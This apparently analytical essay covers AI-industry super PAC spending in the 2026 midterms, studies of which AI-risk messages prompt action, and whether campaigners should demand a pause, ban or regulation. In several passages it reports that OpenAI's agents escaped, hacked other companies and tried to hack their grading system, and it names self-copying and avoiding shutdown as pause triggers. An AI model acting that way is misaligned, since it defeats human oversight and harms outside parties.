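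Every Republican in the table except Ricketts lost, regardless of which side of the AI dispute had supported or opposed them. In a wider count by Fortune, cited by Stan, most Republicans backed by either camp also lost the closest races. If voters had been punishing candidates for taking the industry's money, Republicans backed by Public First should have done noticeably better than those backed by Leading the Future. These races show no sign of that, but there are too few of them to detect a small difference.

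The votes that such sums could gain were also few compared with the national swing. At $200 per net vote, $4.8 million would have gained Graham 24,000 votes. If about 1.7 million people voted, as in South Carolina's 2022 election for governor, that is 1.4 percentage points. According to *Slow Boring candidates won the midterms* (Yglesias, 2026), the national climate was a little more than four points better for Democrats than publicly available information had suggested. A surprise of that size could have canceled out a gain nearly three times as large as the one from Graham's advertisements.

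AI money could also make a safe race risky. In the spring, Leading the Future promised to help Aaron Flint, a Republican running in Montana's 1st District, which Fox News described as reliably Republican. The morning after the election, White still listed the race as too close to call.

### The crypto comparison

Leading the Future copied its approach from Fairshake, a super PAC network funded by the cryptocurrency industry. Fairshake builds up a large fund, attacks candidates who want stricter rules for crypto, and rewards its allies in both parties. It claimed to have backed the winner in 86 of 93 races (92%) in 2026.

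That rate depends mostly on which races Fairshake chose. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that it won all 74 races where its candidate was the clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive races, one more than would be expected from picking sides by coin toss. About half of the $154.5 million Fairshake spent went to the losing side.

This shows that the 92% figure is meaningless, but not that Fairshake's money had no effect. Suppose the money turned two of the 18 competitive races from losses into wins. Fairshake would have won eight without it instead of 10, but nobody could detect that effect from the totals alone. Neither Fairshake's losses nor its easy wins prove whether money works.

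Sherrod Brown's last two elections show how easy it is to misread these results. Brown, a Democrat, lost his Senate seat in Ohio in 2024 after heavy crypto spending against him, and Fairshake said he was leaving "thanks to our efforts". In 2026 the industry spent $64 million to keep him out, and he won. Since 2024 was a good year for Republicans and 2026 was a very good one for Democrats, the national swing is a simpler explanation of both results than advertising suddenly becoming much less effective.

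Crypto groups did better in primaries. Of the $48.5 million they spent in competitive primaries, $30.8 million went to races that ended the way they wanted. That fits the idea that outside money matters more when voters can't rely on party labels, but crypto groups may also have been better at picking winners in primaries.

### What did each side conclude?

Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". The industry did lose in South Carolina and elsewhere, and Congress is likely to be friendlier to AI rules. But the candidate Public First spent the most on also lost, and the Democrats' landslide would probably have produced much the same Congress without Public First.

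Leading the Future claimed early primary wins in the spring, Fox News reported, and in July it still had $31 million ready for the midterms, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). It did not celebrate Bores's defeat, and one critic inferred that the group knew it had not caused the loss. *Tech Industry in Denial That the Midterms Show Everyone Hates Them* (Landymore, 2026) reports that others in the technology industry are convinced the results were not a verdict on Big Tech or data centres. That view is plausible for Congress, where the landslide could explain most of the results, but the local votes on data centres are much harder to reconcile with it.

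Before the election, Hashim went further than Public First, arguing that voters overwhelmingly want AI regulation and that "no amount of PAC money can overcome that". The election did not test this, because Leading the Future spent modestly, seldom argued for its policy in public, and was on the losing side of a landslide. To learn whether its advertisements were less effective than Public First's, researchers would have to compare the swing in districts where each network spent with the swing in similar districts where neither did. They would need many more competitive races than this election offered.

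The results count against a more modest hope in the industry, that a large fund would scare politicians away from AI rules. Candidates kept proposing such rules, and some found it useful to campaign against the industry's money.

Leading the Future may still get something for its money. It spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, where candidates didn't need its help to win. Sledge suspects that the aim was "to buy themselves a few friends in Congress", who could be as useful for stopping regulation as for passing laws. Baumgartner and colleagues' findings suggest the plan is sensible, since even a weak group usually succeeds when it only has to defend existing law. Those friends will be less useful for overriding state laws, because that requires a majority and Democrats now control Congress.

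## Which messages about AI risk move people to act?

Campaigners who want AI restricted disagree about which message to lead with. Some lead with an extinction message, which warns that AI could kill everyone or escape human control. Others lead with near-term harms, which people can see now or expect soon, such as job loss, danger to children or the effects of data centres.

Since most voters already favour caution, either message mainly has to get people to act. But a message can make people more worried without getting anyone to write a letter or donate, and most tests of AI messages have measured only worry or what people say they would do.

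### The Seismic Foundation's ranking

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) is the study most often quoted against extinction messages. On 20 and 21 October 2025, the researchers surveyed 1,063 Americans online to find out which of 18 short messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Three messages covered each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction, and existential risk (extinction).

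Their method is called maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the 18 messages at random, and the person picked the most and the least compelling of the four. The simplest way to score a message is:

score = (times picked as most compelling − times picked as least compelling) ÷ times shown

In this survey, each message appeared about 3,500 times. If people picked a message as the most compelling 1,400 times and as the least compelling 500 times, its score would be (1,400 − 500) ÷ 3,500, or about 0.26.

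MaxDiff makes people choose between messages, which reveals differences that ratings out of ten hide. If asked to rate each message, many people would give nearly everything an eight, and some would rate more generously than others.

Messages about jobs scored highest on average, and messages about extinction scored lowest. Messages about children also did well, and their scores varied the least, so a campaign would be less likely to pick a weak one. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did modestly well, mostly among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Extinction was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth out of six.

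### What can a ranking show?

A MaxDiff ranking can't show that any message causes action. Respondents pick one "most" and one "least" in every question, so the average score across all the messages is always about zero. The ranking could be the same whether all 18 messages were useless or all 18 were excellent. The invented numbers below show two sets of real-world effects that could produce the same ranking.

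| Message | Place in the ranking | Extra signatures per 1,000 readers, if all the messages work | Extra signatures per 1,000 readers, if none of them does much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | First | 60 | 2 |
| Children | Second | 55 | 1 |
| Extinction | Last | 40 | 0 |

If all the messages work, a campaign that insists on talking about extinction loses a third of its possible signatures but still collects many. If none of the messages has much effect, the campaign should focus on something other than its choice of theme.

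The respondents also had to guess what would move them to act, which people are not very good at. MaxDiff scores also favor messages with broad appeal. Suppose an extinction message alarms 5% of its readers so much that they join a campaign, while the other 95% find it silly. It would rank near the bottom, and a message about jobs that everyone finds sensible but nobody acts on would rank near the top, even though the extinction message would be better for a campaign that needs volunteers.

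Trippenbach and colleagues note that warnings of mortal danger moved people in AI safety to act, and conclude that such people are unusual. That is a good reason not to expect a mass movement from the same warnings, but campaigns also need a small number of unusually committed people like these.

Two of the four authors, including Trippenbach, work for the Seismic Foundation. They want more regulation of AI, including to prevent catastrophes, so they had no obvious reason to want extinction messages to fail. But they had an interest in defending the foundation's focus on everyday worries. Only three sentences represented the extinction theme, and someone at MIRI might have written better ones.

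### Do the psychological explanations hold up?

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three reasons why extinction messages would fail. One is terror management theory, which holds that reminders of death make people anxious, which they defend against by clinging to what they already believe. The evidence for this theory is weaker than Trippenbach and colleagues suggest. In Many Labs 4, a large project published in 2022, multiple laboratories repeated one of the classic experiments and found little or no effect.

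Even if the theory is right, it doesn't clearly predict that extinction messages will fail. People who cling to their existing beliefs when reminded of death might cling to their caution about AI. The theory also doesn't easily explain the MaxDiff results, in which messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than messages about extinction, though both bring death to mind.

Another explanation is exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate how fast something grows when it keeps doubling. Psychologists have repeatedly found this bias, even in well-educated people. It could explain why many people think dangerous AI is far away. But it should also make them think AI is far from taking their jobs, and jobs ranked first.

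The remaining explanation is the self-reference effect. In the original experiments in the 1970s, people remembered words better after deciding whether the words described them. Trippenbach and colleagues apply this to politics, arguing that people engage more with dangers they can relate to their own lives. That seems plausible and fits the success of messages about jobs and children, but remembering words is very different from taking political action, such as writing to a senator.

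The 1983 television film *The Day After*, which showed a nuclear attack on the United States, is a possible counterexample to this explanation. Trippenbach and colleagues say it mobilised the public, although no viewer had lived through a nuclear war. They answer that people had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and that millions remembered the bombing of cities in the Second World War. If pictures and partial experience are enough, extinction messages might work better once people have seen AI do something frightening.

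Trippenbach and colleagues admit that nobody has tested these three explanations on AI messages. The explanations are reasonable guesses about why extinction messaging came last, but they add little to the evidence that it would come last elsewhere.

### Which audiences are easiest to reach?

The Seismic Foundation also looked for the people most likely to act. In June 2025 it surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries: the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents placed themselves on 15 scales between opposite statements about AI and the world. Analysts used principal component analysis to combine answers that tended to go together into a few broader dimensions, and software then sorted people with similar answers into 20 groups.

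The foundation picked out five groups that were worried about AI or exposed to it at work, and also more inclined than others to take civic action. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend starting with two of them:

| Segment | Estimated size in the five countries | Who they are | What worries them about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tech-Positive Urbanites | 20.2 million | Well-educated heavy users of AI, mostly in mid-level office jobs, who protest more than average | Their own jobs and finances |
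| World Guardians | 31.2 million | Better-off, slightly older and socially progressive people who vote and sign petitions | Future generations, AI in warfare and politics, and the loss of human relationships |

People who like AI do not necessarily oppose restricting it. The Urbanites, for example, trust AI with their money more than most people do, but they are twice as likely as average to say that AI could soon do almost everything in their job.

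These groupings are less certain than their names suggest. A program designed to find groups will find some even when people's opinions vary smoothly, and other researchers have divided the public differently. *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI* grouped 6,056 Americans and Canadians by who they thought would win and lose from AI, and found that a significant portion saw it as a threat that would harm consumers and replace workers. In Britain, *UK Compass*, based on focus groups and a survey of 2,774 adults, described views as broadly consistent across demographic groups, which would make careful targeting less valuable.

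A campaign also can't look up who is a World Guardian, so it would have to guess from age, income or reading habits. The segments and the message test come from different surveys, so the claim that a message about jobs would move the Urbanites to act is an inference from what they worry about.

### The British trial

In March 2026, Social Change Lab, a British group that studies social movements, published a test with a better design. The results below are as reported in *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*. The lab preregistered the trial, meaning it recorded its plan before collecting data. It randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI, then measured their willingness to act. Because the assignment was random, any differences between the groups afterwards should come from the messages or from luck.

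Environmental harm scored 100 on the lab's index, job loss 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14, the lowest score. Over a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

The post doesn't explain how the lab built the index, but a top score of exactly 100 suggests that the lab scaled the results so that the best message got 100. A score of 14 doesn't mean that 14% of readers acted, and if the lab did scale the results this way, the scores don't show how large the differences between messages were. Suppose zero on the index stands for people who read nothing about AI, and 25% of them would sign the petition. If the environmental message raised that to 35%, the extinction message would have raised it to 26.4%, and the choice of message would matter a lot. If the environmental message raised it only to 26%, the extinction message would have raised it to about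 25.1%, and the choice would matter little.

Luck might also explain some of the ranking. In its funding pitch on Manifund, a fundraising site for charitable projects, the lab planned to divide participants among eight conditions. If it kept to eight, each group had about 430 people. With groups of that size and a quarter of people signing, the trial could reliably detect only a difference in signing of at least eight or nine percentage points. Willingness to act may be easier to measure precisely, but it is further from what campaigners want.

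The petition figure covers everyone in the trial, so it doesn't show whether readers of the extinction message signed less often than the others. A later trial from the same lab is a good reason not to assume they did. Ostarek, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Messaging strategies to inspire public support for the right to protest*, gave about 3,500 UK adults one of five arguments for protest rights or an unrelated text. All five arguments improved attitudes, and three made people more willing to act. Only the argument that protest works got more people to click through to a real petition or a tool for contacting their MP, and the increase was just two points.

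The lab is not neutral about AI. In its pitch, it promised evidence that "AI safety campaigners" could use immediately. But many of those campaigners open with the risk of extinction, so they would not have wanted this result.

Anger was the only emotion that predicted action in the AI trial. The lab randomly assigned only the messages, so people who were already inclined to act may have been angrier from the start. Evidence from social media is mixed. *Moral outrage predicts the virality of petitions for change on social media* examined nearly 1.3 million posts on X that linked to 24,785 petitions. Outraged posts spread further, which brought in more signatures. But among petitions whose posts had spread equally far, those with more outrage got fewer signatures. Anger may be better at attracting attention than at getting people to sign.

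The LessWrong post argues that real campaigns confirm the trial's result. About 300 people came to PauseAI's largest protest, in London in February 2026, while a petition against one data centre in a small Pennsylvania town collected more than 1,800 signatures. But signing a petition is much easier than marching through London. If anything, the turnout is evidence about both messages, because according to *One year of PauseAI UK*, PauseAI shared the march equally with Pull the Plug, a group that campaigns on AI's existing harms.

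### Why did jobs do worse in Britain?

Jobs ranked first in the American survey but scored only 58 in Britain. These results conflict largely because the American survey left out environmental harm, the theme that scored highest in Britain. The two sets of scores also use different scales. Even in Britain, jobs scored four times as high as extinction.

The tasks in the two studies also differed. The Americans compared messages side by side and said which would move them, while the British read about a harm and then said what they would do. People may choose jobs as the most compelling subject because it worries them, without seeing how a petition would help. In Trippenbach and colleagues' focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the risk to political action, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

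A much larger experiment supports that explanation. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. They randomly assigned people to read either no statement or an invented politician's optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement about AI and automation. In the pessimistic statement, the politician predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions and promised to protect workers. People given a statement had to answer questions about it correctly before continuing, so they must at least have read it.

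The pessimistic statement about jobs raised the share who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points, from 64%, but it did not significantly affect whether people were willing to sign a petition. The change in opinion had faded by a follow-up survey about two months later, which found no difference between the groups.

The statements that included praise for AI did lower willingness to sign, the optimistic one by about 3 points and the balanced one by about 3.5. This is a problem for campaigners because their opponents will make sure people hear the optimistic case too.

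Battiston and colleagues also found that about 43% of people said they would sign a Change.org petition, but only about 3% did. The polling company would not allow the link before the end of the survey, so it appeared on a separate screen from the question, and some people may have given up by then. Social Change Lab got more than a quarter of its participants to sign, so the effort involved in signing may matter more than any message tested so far.

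### Do extinction messages change minds at all?

Messages about extinction seem to make people more worried about it. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published the strongest evidence in 2025, from three preregistered experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. They randomly assigned participants to read news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms, or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation.

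This answers a common objection, that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI is already doing. A campaign can apparently raise both subjects without one reducing concern about the other. But participants were much more worried about immediate harms whichever headlines they read, and the experiments measured concern, not action.

The Existential Risk Observatory ran a weaker kind of test in 2023. It asked people about the likely causes of human extinction, showed them an article or video about the danger from AI, and then asked them again. More people named AI the second time, which is to be expected because they had just read or watched a warning about it. Without a comparison group, it's hard to tell whether they had changed their minds or wanted to show that they had been paying attention.

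A survey at Harvard University in March 2026 has the same problem, with a friendlier audience. Soares of MIRI gave a 13-minute talk on the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The physicist Greg Kestin then put questions and counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked some questions of their own. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports on the 89 of about 180 attendees who answered the same questions before and after the event.

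The median estimate of the chance that AI will cause extinction, or something similarly bad, rose from 50% to 70%, but people chose from seven ranges, and the median moved by only one. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people didn't change their answer. People were also told to assume that AI companies would face little outside interference, which probably raised the estimates.

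Newcomers moved most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimate and nobody raised it. These groups are tiny, and anyone who goes to a talk with that title is already interested. Soares was also an author of the study, and MIRI campaigns for a halt.

Still, unlike the other studies, the Harvard event tested a long presentation. Soares and Kestin had about an hour, while an extinction message in MaxDiff is one sentence long. An unfamiliar argument may need more time than a familiar one. If so, extinction could be a poor subject for a leaflet but a good one for a lecture or a book. Nobody has compared the two themes at both lengths.

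How a campaign tells the story may also matter. *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid* describes a study in which 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia each read one of several stories about harm from AI. All the stories raised concern, but those about an identifiable victim raised it more than those built on statistics, apparently because readers found them more vivid. Near-term harms, unlike extinction, have individual victims to describe. In the Seismic Foundation's focus groups, people kept bringing up Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, two teenagers who killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots.

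But vivid stories don't always work. In the MaxDiff survey, a storytelling message about an AI therapist that made someone doubt reality did so badly that it lowered the score of the whole mental health theme. Plain warnings about jobs and children did better. One difference is that the story study measured concern, while the MaxDiff survey asked people to compare messages. A message that affects people may still seem odd beside three sober ones.

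### The case for leading with extinction anyway

Extinction was a weak opening for the general public in all the tests, but there are reasons to use it that the tests didn't measure, including honesty. Many campaigners oppose advanced AI mainly because they think it could kill everyone. If they talk only about jobs, they hide their main reason, and opponents can easily expose them. Trippenbach and colleagues openly describe everyday harms as a route to policies that also guard against catastrophe. A supporter who joined to protect children might feel used on reading that, but a campaign could avoid this by stating both concerns and leading with the more familiar one.

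The message also has to give people a reason to support the campaign's particular demand. Someone alarmed by chatbots that harm teenagers has a reason to want age limits, and someone worried about electricity bills has a reason to oppose a data centre. Neither concern is much of a reason to want an international ban on superintelligence, whereas the danger of losing control of AI is a direct one. Social Change Lab's trial used a petition for AI regulation, so it doesn't show which message would persuade someone to sign a petition for a halt.

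Trippenbach and colleagues hope that anger about suicides will produce safety testing, independent audits and liability rules, which would also help against greater dangers. But they admit that it might produce only age restrictions or symbolic bans, which would calm the public and leave the most powerful systems unrestricted. Their plan therefore suits a campaign for regulation much better than one for a pause.

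The American survey and the British trial were also done before the news in July 2026 that OpenAI's agents had escaped and hacked other companies. Messages about losing control of AI can now start with a real incident instead of a hypothetical one.

That doesn't mean extinction would now come first, since people had worried about losing control for years without doing much about it. But the two kinds of message now overlap, because the July incident made AI escaping human control a near-term harm as well as a step towards extinction. "AI agents broke out and hacked two companies" is short, recent and true, and it supports a demand to restrict the most powerful systems. None of these studies tested a message like this, and campaigners should probably test it before rewriting another message about jobs.

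Campaigns also address more than one audience. The LessWrong post argues against using extinction messages with the public, but attributes ControlAI's success among British lawmakers to them.

### A better test

A better test would randomly assign people to read either one message or an unrelated text of the same length. Comparing the two groups would show whether a message has any effect, which MaxDiff can't. Each theme would need several messages, written by people who believe in that theme, so that one bad sentence doesn't ruin the theme's result. Incidents in which AI escaped control should be a separate theme from extinction.

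Everyone would then see the same petition, with the campaign's real demand. If the campaign wants a pause, it needs to know whether a message about children gets signatures for a pause. The researchers should record who signs and match each signature to the message that person read. Battiston and colleagues could track clicks on the link by message, but not signatures.

The test would also have to be large. Suppose 3% of people sign after reading the unrelated text, as in the Change.org experiment, and a campaign wants to detect a message that raises this to 4%. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of statistical significance, each group needs about:

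n = 7.84 × [0.03 × 0.97 + 0.04 × 0.96] ÷ (0.04 − 0.03)² ≈ 5,300 people

Testing six themes and the unrelated text would take seven groups, or about 37,000 people. A climate study described in The Stanford Daily's *Collective climate action is driven by positive messaging, Stanford research finds* (2026) was nearly that large, comparing 17 kinds of message among 31,324 Americans. Social Change Lab budgeted $13,175 to recruit about 1,600 people, or roughly $8 each. At that rate, recruiting 37,000 would cost about $300,000, which is less than American Mission spent on a single advertisement in a Texas primary.

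The same participants could help answer other questions. Half of each group could also read a sentence about a successful campaign, since evidence that protest works was the only argument that changed behaviour in Ostarek and colleagues' trial. The added sentence might help extinction messages most, if those messages fail because people feel powerless. Some participants could read an industry reply before seeing the petition, and everyone could get another request to act a month later.

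People paid to take a survey read more carefully than people scrolling through their phones. Shreedhar, Hinton and Thomas-Walters (2026), in *Tell don't ask*, avoided this problem by working with the climate group Extinction Rebellion to test its messages on more than 350,000 Facebook users in three cities. PauseAI or ControlAI could do the same with advertisements they already plan to run, by showing different messages in randomly chosen areas and counting how many people in each area write to their representatives.

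## Should a campaign ask for a pause, a ban or regulation?

An ideal demand would be easy to understand, popular, and effective if a government granted it, but campaigners usually have to trade some of one quality for more of another. "Pause AI" is easy to understand, but some voters will think it goes too far. Safety standards are more popular, but companies might meet them and still build something dangerous. A treaty that halts development whenever a model fails certain tests might do a lot of good, but it takes a page to explain.

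### The case for a two-word demand

In 2023 Holly Elmore, who was organising protests for a pause, discussed slogans with Rob Miles, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety (Elmore, Miles and jacobjacob, *Holly Elmore and Rob Miles dialogue on AI Safety Advocacy*). Elmore argues that protesters get so little of anyone's attention that an exact policy would only confuse people. She thinks people who see "Pause AI" take away the broader idea that AI is dangerous and that there is a solution that doesn't involve building it. She also wants companies to have to prove that AI is safe, instead of critics having to prove that it is dangerous. She worries that people who misunderstand slogans about making AI safe may hear support for building it.

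During the conversation, someone objected that people might also misread "pause" as a call to halt all AI, including harmless systems that could save lives. Elmore answered that she did mean to pause both development and deployment, though she added "I think". PauseAI's own demand covers only the most powerful general systems. Two people could carry the same sign and disagree about whether a hospital may install a new program that reads X-rays. That misunderstanding wouldn't make AI more dangerous, which is Elmore's main concern, but it would make the campaign easier for opponents to criticize.

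Miles thought any given policy had at least a 20% chance of making things worse, so shouting for one felt almost dishonest to him. His own protest sign had read "Careful Now".

### Do people prefer regulation?

In April 2023, Rethink Priorities polled the US public about both a pause and regulation (Elsey and Moss, 2023, *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*). One question was about a temporary pause on some types of AI development, as Rethink Priorities describes it in *New surveys find that most Americans support AI regulation* (2023). The other was about a federal AI regulator like the Food and Drug Administration.

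In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute, a research group that polls Americans about AI, made 1,007 likely voters choose between policies. *The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) calls one option a ban, but most campaigners would call it a pause. According to the full wording in *AI Toplines* (AI Policy Institute, 2026), the policy would make it illegal "for the time being" to build systems more powerful than today's, until research proved them safe.

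| Poll | Question | Result | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elsey and Moss | Temporary pause on some AI development | 51% support, 25% oppose | 26 points |
| Elsey and Moss | Federal agency to regulate AI | 70% yes, 21% no | 49 points |
| AI Policy Institute | Safety standards or no regulation | 78% standards, 8% no regulation | 70 points |
| AI Policy Institute | Safety standards or temporary ban | 66% standards, 21% ban | 45 points |
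| AI Policy Institute | Temporary ban or no regulation | 63% ban, 17% no regulation | 46 points |

In the 2023 poll, support exceeded opposition by nearly twice as much for regulation as for a pause, but opposition to the two differed by only four points. Most of the 19-point gap in support comes from the 20% who were neutral about a pause. The results for regulation include only yes, no and don't know. Among people who took a side, 67% supported a pause and 77% supported regulation, so the real gap is probably closer to 10 points than to 19.

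The Future of Life Institute found a similarly small gap between support for regulation and support for a pause in October 2025. In its poll, 73% favoured "slow, heavily regulated" development. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, reports that 64% wanted an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers prove it safe.

In 2023, the idea of a federal regulator appealed more to Democrats than to others, but the idea of a pause did not. Elsey and Moss suggest this may be because some people imagined companies pausing voluntarily, without government involvement.

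The 2026 poll, which made people choose between policies, is less encouraging for pause campaigners. The same temporary ban got 63% support when the alternative was no regulation, but only 21% when the alternative was safety standards. A pause campaign therefore does well when voters think the alternative is doing nothing, but loses much of that support if someone offers them a reasonable-sounding rule. On this evidence, a company that proposes moderate safeguards is a more serious competitor for public support than Leading the Future.

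The wording gave the standards a large advantage, though, because it said they would require models to include guardrails against extreme risks, including AI evading human control. Anyone who believed those guardrails would work could choose the standards and get the safety without the ban. Many campaigners want a pause because they think nobody knows how to build such guardrails. According to the institute's report, its central questions include the case against regulation, but the published wording of these three questions contains no argument against the standards.

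Milder demands are not always more popular. When the institute gave arguments on both sides, 59% supported government testing of AI models for national security risks and 23% opposed it, while 55% wanted the United States to work with other countries on shared safety standards. Among Republicans, 49% supported working on shared standards and 33% opposed it. A global pause would need much more international cooperation than shared standards would.

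### Should the pause wait for a trigger?

A conditional pause might begin when a model fails a safety test, for example by copying itself to other computers and avoiding shutdown. People who disagree about how dangerous AI is today can still agree on what to do if a model fails such a test. The demand should provoke less opposition than a call for an immediate pause, because nobody has to give up anything they are already doing. Safety researchers would also have stronger models to study by the time the pause began, and the failed test would give the public a reason to support the pause.

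However, the demand is harder to explain, companies could design models to pass the tests, and the tests might detect the danger too late. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, doubts that regulators can avoid disputed judgment calls about when to block a model. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), he still wants governments to be able to block models but has more faith in limits on the computing power companies may use for AI research.

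OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026 that its agents had escaped was about as clear a trigger for a pause as campaigners could have wanted. Amodei describes a swarm of agents attacking targets unrelated to their task and trying to hack the system that graded them. No pause followed, and OpenAI released a new model, Astra, on 3 September. A trigger has little effect unless a law or binding agreement specifies what must happen next.

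A condition can also be so strict that the pause starts immediately. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it. If nobody can show that, the rule has the same effect as a pause, but its wording is more popular.

### Is a pause bad politics?

*Pausing AI might be good policy, but it's bad politics* (Clare, 2023) compares AI campaigners with people who block new housing near their homes. Those people call themselves environmental campaigners or advocates of affordable housing, and rarely say they oppose new homes. They ask only that the homes be affordable or leave birds' habitats alone. Such demands are hard to argue with, but enough of them can stop a development. An AI campaign could similarly ask companies to prove that their models are safe before releasing them, without mentioning a pause.

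This might work, but a campaigner who privately expects every company to fail the test is asking for a pause while pretending not to, and legislators may notice. Campaigners against nuclear power and genetically modified crops won restrictions in many countries while opposing those technologies openly. Housing is also easier to restrict than AI, because builders can't argue, as AI companies can, that restrictions would let China get ahead.

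The writer Anton Leicht makes a harsher case against pausing, which he calls "bad policy and worse politics". *Press Play To Continue* (Leicht) responds to a bill from Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez that would halt the construction of data centres. He argues that the bill would crash the AI market as well as pause progress. Opponents could easily turn that into a television advertisement.

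On 3 September, Bernie Sanders became the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* combines that ban with a pause on advanced AI that would last until a new federal regulator was running and had set clear rules.

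Sanders and Casar define superintelligence to include AI that matches human abilities across "a broad range of domains or tasks". That is a much lower bar than outperforming all humans at nearly everything, and some people would argue that the best current models already meet it. The word "ban" is clear enough, but voters who support one might be surprised by how much it would cover.

### Does an extreme demand make a moderate one easier?

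Some campaigners defend the call for a pause even if no government will grant it. They appeal to the "Overton window", the range of policies that people consider reasonable at a given time. Joseph Overton, who worked at a free-market think tank, argued that politicians mostly choose from within that range, so campaigners should try to move it. If PauseAI demands a halt to AI development, a law requiring safety audits may start to look like a compromise. In this way, a movement's extreme groups could help its moderate ones, an outcome researchers call a positive radical flank effect.

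Extinction Rebellion's protests may have helped bring about Britain's net-zero target, but the government was already considering one. Ministers had asked their climate advisers to look at a net-zero target in October 2018, about two weeks before the group launched. Extinction Rebellion demanded that Britain cut its net greenhouse gas emissions to zero by 2025, and in 2019 the government adopted a more moderate target of 2050.

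An extreme demand might also help a campaign through anchoring. Psychologists have found that the first number people hear tends to pull their later judgments towards it, which is why negotiators often open with a high price. But negotiators who want a deal have to respond to each other, and Congress can ignore PauseAI. The demand may also affect how voters see the campaign instead of the policy. If they know AI safety groups as the people who want to shut AI down, they may see a modest audit bill as the first step towards a shutdown.

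A campaign that asks for more than it wants can also lose credibility. Elmore mentioned a fellow protest organiser who was more confident that advocating a pause was good than that a pause itself was good. When people concerned about AI risk debated a pause online in autumn 2023, nobody defended a simple six-month halt, although many of them had signed that year's letter asking for one. A legislator who learns that a group doesn't believe in its own demand has little reason to trust its technical advice.

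To widen the debate more honestly, Miles wanted enough groups to cover the whole range of opinion, each asking for the policy it actually believes in. PauseAI could then argue for a halt while another group argued for audits.

### Can a demand come too early?

Critics of the 2023 letter also thought a six-month pause would bring little benefit and use up much of a campaign's political capital, meaning its limited supply of attention and goodwill. If nothing bad happened during the pause, people might decide it had been pointless and refuse a more useful one later.

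Campaigners can reply that laws and treaties take years, so anyone who waits until the danger is clear will start too late. A failed demand can also leave a movement with more supporters than it had before. The critics' argument is stronger against a pause that governments impose too early than against a campaign that asks for one.

Others fear that a pause would last too long. Barnett (2023), in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, estimates a 10% to 50% chance that society will legally restrict advanced AI with no fixed end date and delay its spread by more than ten years. He thinks a temporary pause could turn into such a restriction because nobody knows how to prove that an AI system is safe. People worried about their jobs might also fight to keep the pause. The longer it lasted, the more computing power companies could use once it ended, so governments might fear that lifting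 it would cause a sudden jump in AI's abilities.

Barnett's historical examples are mixed. Scientists lifted their 1974 moratorium on some genetic engineering experiments fairly quickly. Germany's three-month nuclear moratorium after the Fukushima accident in 2011 became part of a permanent phase-out, but Germany had already passed a phase-out law in 2002 and only recently weakened it. Barnett also cites the 1958 halt to nuclear tests, which preceded a 1963 treaty banning most of them. But the halt collapsed in 1961, when the Soviet Union and the United States resumed testing, so the ban needed new negotiations.

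A clear end condition would reduce the risk of a pause becoming permanent. Sanders and Casar would end their pause once a regulator is created, which a government can achieve, although the regulator could then refuse to approve anything. Barnett also argues that a pause lasting more than a few decades would probably require a global police state, because training powerful AI keeps getting cheaper. That is a serious objection to a permanent ban, but it also makes a pause less likely to become permanent by accident. Elmore would happily accept a delay of some decades, so the worry about a pause lasting too long applies mainly to supporters who want a short one.

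### Did the early demands work?

In September 2026 the heads of the leading AI companies backed a slowdown, three and a half years after the pause letter. On 30 November Amodei made a more specific proposal, that companies be required to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days after training a significantly more capable model before using it to improve future ones. A government agency could extend the wait substantially. He still opposes a general pause, but Anthropic will try a voluntary wait of 14 days.

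The Overton argument predicts roughly this outcome, with a company chief rejecting a pause while offering a moderate slowdown. But Amodei dismisses the 2023 demand for a pause and attributes his change of mind to two developments in the summer of 2026: AI had begun to speed up AI research, and OpenAI's agents had attacked other companies. The timing supports his account, since campaigners had demanded a pause for years and the companies changed their position within weeks of the attacks.

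Amodei may not know everything that influenced him, and he has little reason to give protesters credit. The companies may also have had commercial motives. *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* (Albergotti, 2026) suggests that spending billions to build the biggest model may not be the best sales pitch. It's impossible to say how much the early demands contributed, because there is no version of 2026 without a pause campaign to compare against.

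The events of 2026 are better evidence about political capital. Some critics had feared that an early demand would make people less willing to act later. The 2023 letter failed, but it did not prevent company heads from later changing their position on a slowdown. The same can't be said of legislators, because Congress has not passed a pause or a waiting period.

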